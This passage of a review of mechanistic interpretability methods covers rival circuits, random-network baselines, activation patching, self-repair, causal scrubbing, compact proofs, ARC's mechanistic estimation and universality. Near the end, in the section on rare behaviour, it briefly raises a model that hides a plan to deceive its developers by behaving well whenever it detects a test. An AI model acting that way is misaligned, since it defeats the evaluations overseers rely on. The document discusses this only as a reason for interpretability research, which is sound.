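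Four neurons were enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". For some questions, two subsets of the full group of neurons, with no neuron in common, could each change the model's preference. This happened in 3 of the 10 questions whose answer the full group could change in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results. Finding two ways to change an answer isn't quite the same as finding two explanations of how the model reached it, but a researcher who reports one such group of neurons shouldn't assume it is the only one.

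### Should researchers insist on one explanation?

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. The first is to look for stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network. That requirement would rule out an explanation of the four-neuron network that mentions only p and q, because r and s also affect the network's output. People who believe that a network implements one true algorithm have a particular reason to want stricter criteria, because they need evidence that identifies that algorithm.

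Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations as long as each one lets them predict and control the network. Physicists do something similar with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

The comparison with physics holds only for explanations that make the same predictions, and rival circuits often don't. Someone who thought the network used only p and q to compute XOR would expect it to fail without them, but it would still compute XOR. Anyone who wants to remove an ability from a model therefore needs to know about the rival circuits, even if they don't care which explanation is true. Accepting several explanations seems harmless only when they agree on the predictions that matter for the purpose at hand.

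### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe predicted this from the activations with some success. Heap and colleagues also found interpretable features in random transformers, using autoencoders.

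The researchers conclude that people should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Before judging an explanation, people should specify which questions about the network it must answer, what form it may take and how to score its mistakes. They should then report how uncertain the result is and compare the explanation with explicit alternatives, such as the hypothesis that the network does nothing relevant to the task.

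For a probe, the comparison might work as follows. The researcher trains the probe on the real network and records its accuracy. They repeat the whole procedure on *B* copies of the network with random weights, and compute

p-value = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In this test on BERT, probes for whether a review was favourable beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A third test, on Pythia-160M, checked whether a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did better, clearly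 so by the final layers.

Words like "awful" presumably leave traces in the activations even when the layers are random, so the test measures what training added to information that was already in the text. It doesn't show that BERT ignores whether a review is favourable. A different comparison, shuffling the labels, tests whether the probe found any relationship at all.

Passing the test would not make an explanation unique either. The four-neuron XOR network would easily beat a collection of random networks but still have two circuits. The researchers accept this and call the comparison with random networks a low bar. They distinguish *underspecification*, where many explanations fit because the data hardly constrain them, from *overdetermination*, where the network has several pathways that are each sufficient. The usual remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation,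 while overdetermination requires more varied interventions.

### From an observation to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues break the problem down further by setting out principles for getting from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. Each principle is meant to prevent a different mistake, and a single study may address only some of them, in any order.

Results can depend on how researchers measure them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before patching. One adds random noise to the vectors for key words such as "Eiffel Tower", and the other replaces those words with similar ones, such as "Colosseum". When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the results with noise suggested that MLP layers around layer 16 were especially important. Replacing the words gave a peak between a half and a fifth as high.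 On indirect object identification, the two methods picked out different attention heads. With noise, some measures suggested that a head which detects repeated names was harming the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never normally reaches, and they recommend replacing words instead.

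Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat their choice of what kind of object to describe as a hypothesis. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of whole components with circuits of single neurons in five language models. The component circuits were similar across examples of a task, but also across tasks, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The neuron circuits were more specific to a task but varied between examples of it. Whether a task appears to have one circuit or many can therefore depend on what the circuits are made of.

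A network may also represent information that it doesn't use. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Using only the weights, they identified neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words related to truth, such as "true" or "lie". They then replaced each one's activation with its value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. Some of the other directions had no measurable effect and some pushed towards the wrong answer, but these differences could not be predicted from their labels.

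A part can also matter without doing what it appears to do. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to new questions, but it doesn't show that the neurons help the model find the capital. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The later parts of the model needed a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that the signal contained information about which capital was correct.

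### Self-repair

Knowing what each part does still leaves open how the parts depend on one another, and self-repair makes this hard to work out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If a researcher removes the head and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3.

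*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found self-repair in many of the later layers. The self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Up to about 30% of it came from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so layer normalisation divides the stream by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. *The Hydra Effect* had already reported self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was the cause in GPT-2 small, can't be the whole explanation.

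When the name movers are removed from that model, it partly repairs itself, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of this self-repair to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers they have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's score by less.

Ahmad and colleagues think this kind of opposition explains much more of self-repair. People often describe backup heads as reserves that switch on when something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such parts are "counterweights", which always oppose the signal from another part, so removing that signal merely removes the opposition. To test this, they varied the signal gradually. They write λ for its strength, where 1 is normal, 0 means no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A reserve would do nothing until the signal had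 dropped far enough, but a counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is what the part contributes when λ is 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Of the 81 directions tested in the true-or-false task, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the range. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the account, and all seven were counterweights.

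This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, since many smooth curves through the same three points would have made similar predictions. The evidence also comes from two narrow tasks. But the experiment distinguished between two accounts of how the parts depend on each other, which deleting a part could not have done.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

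Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences, where the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They ran an automatic circuit search three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

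Much of the circuits' apparent specialisation came from the search itself, since even repeated searches on the same band returned different circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and different bands used different connections, but connections found with only one band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands suggested that they were interchangeable too.

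A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different parts, and the same procedure detected the difference. This result depended on testing only the connections in each circuit. Keeping every connection that leaves a selected component, as many studies do, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the difference.

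Sometimes the mechanisms do differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In some pairs, including versions of indirect object identification, neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other. So a difference in wiring shows little by itself, and testing each circuit on the other variant is more informative.

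### Which ambiguities can more data remove?

More data can remove ambiguities due to chance. Makou and colleagues suggest running a circuit search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Using a larger number of random networks makes a comparison like the one in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* more precise. New kinds of data can also distinguish between explanations that make different predictions, as partial interventions did for reserves and counterweights.

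More data can't single out one explanation when the question has several correct answers. If a researcher asks which neurons in the four-neuron network are enough to compute XOR, p and q are one correct answer and r and s are another, and testing more inputs will only confirm both. If the researcher instead asks how the output responds to every possible change to the four neurons, the explanation has to include all four. Asking about fewer interventions never rules out an explanation, because an explanation that passes a set of tests also passes any subset of them.

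p can be read as either OR or AND only if every variable in the explanation has to be true or false. If a variable can take three values, p is the number of inputs that are 1.

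## How much must an explanation account for?

A researcher can ask what happens under every possible change to a network of four neurons. Explanations of larger networks always leave something out, so researchers need to know how much. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% is one such measurement, for a single task. Other researchers have since proposed more general measures, and they disagree about how high an explanation must score.

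### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, presents a method for testing a precise hypothesis about how a network does a task. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, the researcher should be able to replace many activations with ones from other inputs without harming performance. The researcher makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, all at once, and measures how much performance drops.

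Suppose a network receives three numbers and determines whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher hypothesizes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. They can replace B's activation with one from any input whose second number is above 3, and C's with one from any input. In a deeper network, they work backwards from the output and do the same for the parts that feed into A and B.

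Redwood prefers to replace activations with ones from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because this removes only the information about the current input and keeps the range of values that later parts of the network normally receive.

The usual score is the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

The model loss is that of the unaltered network, and the scrubbed loss is what the researcher measures after the replacements. For the baseline, Redwood shuffled the right answers, so that the network's outputs had nothing to do with them. With a baseline loss of 8.0, a model loss of 3.0 and a scrubbed loss of 3.5, the share is

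(8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 4.5 / 5.0 = 90%

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The first claim in its hypothesis was about which three attention heads matter and what each checks. Two more were about where those heads get their information. The first claim plus one of these recovered 88% of the loss, the first plus the other recovered 84%, and all three together recovered 72%. In a second study, on a two-layer language model, the simple textbook account of induction heads recovered only 35%. Redwood raised this to 86% with several changes, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

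A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. The fuller hypothesis could therefore drop to 72% without being a worse explanation. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no replacements and would score 100%. This makes a score hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis was.

False or incomplete hypotheses can also score well. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't reveal that the researcher has named the wrong one. A hypothesis may score higher if it leaves out parts that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that they most regretted having thought they knew what the percentages meant.

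### Why 90% can be a poor score

Suppose a much smaller model has a loss of 3.4 on the same text. It would score 92% on the scale above, so replacing the large model with the small one would raise the loss less than replacing it with the explanation. The explanation might cover only what both models have learned, such as grammar and common phrases. The percentage also depends on the baseline. If the baseline loss were 5.0 instead of 8.0, the same scrubbed loss would count as 75% recovered.

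This problem came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written discussion between Neel Nanda and two of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. Greenblatt and Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over a bad enough baseline. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation would perform no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs. He therefore thought that explanations of large models need to recover about 99%, because otherwise they might cover only abilities that nobody was worried about.

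Existing explanations fell far short of that. Nanda's best example was his students' account of a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses repeated words. The account recovered 77% of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40%. The Redwood researchers guessed that code that only continues exact repeats would recover 10–20% of what an induction head contributes.

Nanda found the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted that an explanation needs to reach 99%. He expected models to consist largely of simple heuristics that interact in messy ways, and he suspected that some of the shortfall comes from the ablation, which puts the network into unusual states. The others saw no reason to attribute the shortfall to the ablation rather than the explanation. Nanda also argued that GPT-4 is much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly better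 everywhere, and that an explanation of those places would be valuable whatever its overall score.

That last argument seems right, but it is as much an objection to the measure as to the threshold. If the important differences are concentrated in a few places, an explanation that scores 50% could include them while one that scores 99% misses them. One remedy raised in the discussion is to choose tasks on which the two models differ a lot. GPT-4 solved about 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 about 20%, so an explanation that preserved a success rate of 40% would have to include something the weaker model lacked. Greenblatt also suggested converting the loss into the amount of training that would produce it, as Bushnaq and colleagues later did for their weight decomposition.

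### Variables that screen off the rest

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, joined the comments on the dialogue. He accepted that precision has to be high, and called 99% a reasonable everyday standard, but he didn't think that researchers need a complete mechanism to reach it. He would look for a small set of variables *Z* that determines some other part of the system, *Y*, so well that everything else, *X*, adds nothing:

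P(*Y* | *Z*, *X*) = P(*Y* | *Z*)

*Z* is then said to screen off *X* from *Y*. If some neurons in the network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* hold the sum *a* + *b*, and later layers use only that sum and *c*, then the sum and *c* together screen off *a* and *b* from the output. A researcher who established this would not know how the network adds *a* and *b*, but they could rule out every account in which later layers use *a* on its own. Wentworth thinks results like this would be useful in themselves and would narrow the search for the mechanism.

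One respondent argued that circuit researchers already want to find a few variables that account for a behaviour, but fail because accounting for 99% of it requires including a large fraction of the network. Wentworth blamed primitive methods, particularly the habit of looking only for linear structure, while the respondent suspected that networks really are that messy.

Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude come fairly close to a test of screening off. Once the part of an activation outside the J-space could no longer affect the J-space, swapping it rarely changed the model's answer. The answer still changed too often to meet a 99% standard, and the experiment covered only one kind of question, but the researchers got this result without identifying a circuit.

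### Shorter proofs

Causal scrubbing measures performance on a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) evaluates explanations by the proofs they make possible. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to skip cases, and a researcher must know something about how the network works to justify skipping them. A shorter proof therefore indicates more understanding, provided the accuracy it guarantees is still high.

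Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The simple explanation of how they work is that the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to one that is smaller by 1, and copies what it attends to. When the input is 10, 20, 30 and 40, nearly all the attention goes to 40.

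The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different degrees, and ran them on every model. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also what the head attends to | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |

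The cubic proof is much shorter because the researcher has to check only certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. If one of these one-layer networks is right on those sequences, it must also be right on sequences that mix them.

Shorter proofs guaranteed less because a proof must assume that the unexplained parts do as much harm as possible, whereas causal scrubbing replaces the unexplained activations with random ones. How much this assumption weakens the guarantee depends partly on how faithful the explanation is. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter for models whose attention really did depend almost entirely on the size of each number. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the proof method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

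The main obstacle was that small errors could add up. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices, each of which is close to a single simple pattern. In the real network, the errors from these approximations hardly build up, but nobody could explain why, so the proof had to assume that they combine in the worst way. This gave a limit on the error that was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up. If they are right, even an excellent explanation of a large network might not yield a useful proof, because a network with many layers would have far more such errors. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

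### Explanation as estimation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, works on estimates of this kind. In *AlgZoo* (January 2026), ARC takes the position that an explanation of a trained model is a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss. An estimate is mechanistic if a researcher or a program deduces it from the model's structure instead of generalising from examples. If a model must choose between ten options, guessing before any analysis that it is right 10% of the time is already a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one. ARC has two ways to tell a good estimate from a crude one.

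The more practical way is to compare it with sampling. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, running it on *N* random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

If a model is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 runs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the model. ARC made beating sampling its main goal in 2025, as *Competing with sampling* describes. It conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the model, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton presents the principle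 as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

The other way, called surprise accounting, sets a standard for full understanding and measures surprise in bits. An outcome with probability *p* has log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin flip has one bit and a one-in-1,024 coincidence has ten.

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

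The first term counts the coincidences that the researcher finds in the weights and relies on. The second measures how unexpected the model's accuracy still is once those coincidences are taken into account. ARC considers a model fully understood if the two terms add up to no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training can account for that many coincidences, but if an explanation needs more, the researcher has probably missed a simpler reason why the model works.

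### Networks that find the second-largest number

ARC published a collection of tiny trained networks that researchers can use to test such ideas. The family it has studied longest consists of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second largest. At each step a network updates its neurons *h* from their old values and the new number *x*:

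new *h* = ReLU(*W*ʰʰ × old *h* + *W*ʰⁱ × *x*)

At the end, a third matrix turns *h* into one score for each position.

The smallest network has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, so the second largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand:

new *h*₁ = ReLU(−*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *x*)
new *h*₂ = ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂ − *x*)

Both neurons start at zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step, and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position's score is *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 2 and the second's is −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, where the 3 was. In general, the first position's score is the second number minus the first number, so it is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

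The trained network is messier and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC showed that the difference between the network's two scores is made of six linear pieces, each of the form *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁. In four of them, the coefficients differ in the direction that guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This small difference creates thin slivers of inputs on which the network errs, and their size implies an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

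In its surprise accounting, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for which coefficient was larger in the four pieces, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. The calculation was almost exact, so hardly any surprise remained, and the total was about 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about that much optimisation, so it counts the network as fully understood. But it didn't measure the optimisation separately, so that conclusion is partly a judgement.

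Going through the pieces one by one works only because there are six. The number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, so in a deeper network the total surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. A long enough list of cases therefore doesn't count as understanding under surprise accounting, which seems right.

The next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, and is 98.5% accurate on lists of three numbers. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC hesitantly considers this network more or less fully understood.

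The third has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. Several of them approximately compute the largest number in the list with one number left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest. In the list 2, 9, 7, the result is 7 if the 9 is left out, and 9 otherwise. ARC then used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

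But the network built by hand needs 22 neurons, and the trained one has only 16. Most of the other eleven neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the network's neurons to those in its own design. ARC had a good idea of how a network could do the task, but no good estimate of how often this one succeeds. It said matching sampling on this model would be a major breakthrough and posed this as a public challenge.

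At least one reader, Martin Keane, made real progress. He found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts the network's performance. The neurons follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle on the spiral determines which position it outputs. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest or the second largest number came first. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. He also found that once one knows which neurons are active at each step, the whole computation is linear, so ordinary linear algebra applies. Keane thought he was getting close, but he had not deduced the network's accuracy from his description of how it works. As of December 2026, no person or AI system seems to have published an estimate that meets ARC's challenge.

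### Estimates for untrained networks

ARC's main result since then concerns untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes how to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any inputs. The method carries an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer. It treats the activations as roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) and tracks the most important departures from that shape.

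Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε in a network of width *n*, while ARC's best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the operations, though they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. They did even better on rare events. Running a network *N* times reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in *N*, but with similar compute ARC could sometimes estimate probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%.

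These results show that, in at least one setting, a program can extract more information about a network by analysing its weights than by running it. They don't help with the 432-parameter model, because the method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, the departures from randomness that the method leaves out may be the ones that matter, and ARC doesn't yet know how to find them. ARC has also launched a public contest for better estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it covers only random networks.

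According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC's broader conjecture would imply that someone with the training history of two chess networks could estimate how often one beats the other by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, says he thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

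### Would anyone understand the estimate?

A program could estimate a model's loss very accurately by tracking millions of correlations that no person could follow. ARC accepts this and says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". Gross and colleagues likewise report that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights about the models. By contrast, in the 432-parameter network, the idea of leaving one number out is easy to understand but didn't yield a good estimate.

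Whether unreadable estimates are a problem depends on their purpose. ARC wants to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, then train the model against any predicted bad behavior. A computer can do both without anyone reading the explanation. Someone who wants to learn from a model, or to decide whether its reasons are good, needs an explanation they can read, and a low error doesn't show that an explanation is readable.

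### Rare behaviour

An average can also hide the behaviour people most want to know about. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, and an explanation that misses this raises the loss on that input by 10. The average loss rises by 0.00001. In the earlier example, where the baseline's loss and the model's differ by 5.0, this lowers the share of loss recovered by 0.0002 percentage points, so even a score of 99.99% would be no evidence that the explanation covers the dangerous behaviour. Similarly, a proof of 95% accuracy does not establish which inputs make up the other 5%.

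ARC has a partial answer, since its methods can estimate quantities other than the average loss, including the probability of a rare event. But someone has to define the event precisely enough to estimate its probability, and the method that estimated rare events well in ARC's tests works only on networks with random weights.

### Explanations that cover very little

If 99% is the right standard, no published explanation of a realistic language model comes close. Shlegeris drew that conclusion from causal scrubbing. He later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood Research to give up interpretability within a few months. He now thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

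By that standard, a very incomplete explanation can be useful. A commenter on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* described a study of a CLIP-based image classifier whose training images contained misleading clues. The researchers knew only roughly which attention heads dealt with texture, colour or location. They removed the heads that seemed most likely to pick up the misleading clues, and the classifier then generalised as they wanted, without better training data.

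The CLIP researchers could check their work by testing the classifier on new images. Testing can't show that a model has no hidden plan to deceive its developers, because the model might behave well whenever it detects a test. The unexplained part of the model then matters a great deal because, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued, the plan could be there.

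## What would turn separate explanations into a theory?

A complete explanation of one network would still describe only that network. Companies release new models every few months, and researchers who start from scratch each time will end up with a catalogue of findings, such as name movers in GPT-2 small, curve detectors in InceptionV1, and circles in networks that do modular addition. A theory would also let them make falsifiable predictions about what is inside networks that nobody has examined.

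In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, John Wentworth imagines a researcher who notices an interpretable filter in one trained network. Suppose someone has already proved a theorem about the kinds of structure that training favours. The researcher could use it to trace the filter back to a regularity in the data, and then to identify the circuits that should represent the same regularity in other networks, perhaps with different architectures. The theorem is hypothetical, but it would let the researcher predict what to expect in another network before looking, which a catalogue of separate explanations would not.

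### Olah's three claims as a theory

The three claims that Olah and colleagues made in 2020 are the first candidate for a theory. The first two are that features are the basic units of networks and that weights connect them into circuits. If these are true, researchers know what to look for in any network. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, so researchers can use what they find in one network to predict what they will find in others. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for universality was thin. It included curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures.

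"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that universality, its claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, might lead to something like a periodic table of visual features. If universality failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models. Chemists could use the gaps in Mendeleev's table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements, but the paper's three claims imply only that features will recur, not which features a new network will contain. Its first claim, that features are the basic units of neural networks, is also hard to refute while researchers disagree about what a feature is.

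### How universality has fared

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman, 2024) tested whether circuits persist by following Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training, on simple tasks such as indirect object identification. Models of different sizes acquired each ability and the kinds of attention head that support it after similar amounts of text. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing a job and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

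The Pythia models share a design and training data, so this is a fairly easy test. Sun and Toneva ran a harder one by comparing GPT-2 and Pythia models, and found that the two families identify indirect objects differently. A researcher could probably have predicted the circuit in a larger Pythia model well from a smaller one, but not from GPT-2 small.

Small networks allow a more exact test. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on groups, which are collections of operations that can follow one another, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Mathematicians can represent each operation *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply such matrices and give each candidate answer *c* the score

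tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. In modular addition, ρ(*a*) is a rotation by the angle *wa*, and the score comes to 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the score in the "clock" algorithm.

Most groups have several such representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used this algorithm, but that which representations a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Universality therefore held only for the family of possible circuits.

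Single neurons recur much less across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. Most of these universal neurons had clear interpretations. With so few shared neurons, a description of one model's neurons would be a poor guide to another's. Most neurons could still have one main job, as Cammarata claims, because networks could divide the same work among their neurons in different ways.

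Learned features seem to recur more often. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with a Mamba model, which processes text without attention. Most features that sparse autoencoders found in one model had a similar counterpart in the other, but that could simply be because both were trained on similar text. Better evidence is the Mamba model's circuit for continuing repeated patterns, which resembled the induction circuit in transformers but was made of different components.

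Universality seems most credible for algorithms and kinds of component, and least credible for particular neurons and heads. But even algorithms can differ between models, as they do between GPT-2 and Pythia, so it isn't safe to assume that every language model does a task in the same way.

### Choosing between two accounts of the same networks

A theory also has to generalise from correct explanations, and researchers disagree about how the group networks work. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects. They argued that these networks use a different algorithm, in which neurons sort the reorderings into classes called cosets. For example, one coset contains every reordering that moves the second object to third place. If *b* does this, and *a* moves whatever is in third place to fifth,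 then doing *b* followed by *a* moves the second object to fifth place. A neuron can detect one such pair of moves without multiplying matrices, and many neurons together can narrow the answer down to one reordering.

The networks' weights consist largely of patterns belonging to a few representations, which was part of the evidence for the matrix account. But weights that depend only on where one object goes also consist of such patterns, so this evidence fits both accounts.

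Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss how to choose in such cases in *Evaluating Explanations*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, but two falsifiable explanations can both survive the tests so far. They therefore collect "explanatory virtues" from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

- Bayesians ask how probable an explanation makes the evidence, and how plausible it was beforehand.
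- Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
- The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that nobody could change their details and still account for the evidence.
- The nomological tradition values explanations that derive from general laws.

Neither account of the group networks wins on every virtue.

| Virtue | Matrix account | Coset account |
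|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the overall pattern in the weights | Fits that pattern and the responses of single neurons |
| Scope | Covers every finite group | Needs a group with useful cosets, which addition modulo a prime lacks |
| Hard to vary | Leaves much open about how neurons multiply matrices | Specifies which inputs a neuron should distinguish |
| Derives from general laws | Uses one theorem for all groups | Depends on the cosets of each group |

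The entry on scope may change, because McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition relies on something like approximate cosets. Kuhn thought scientists could agree on the virtues and still reasonably weigh them differently.

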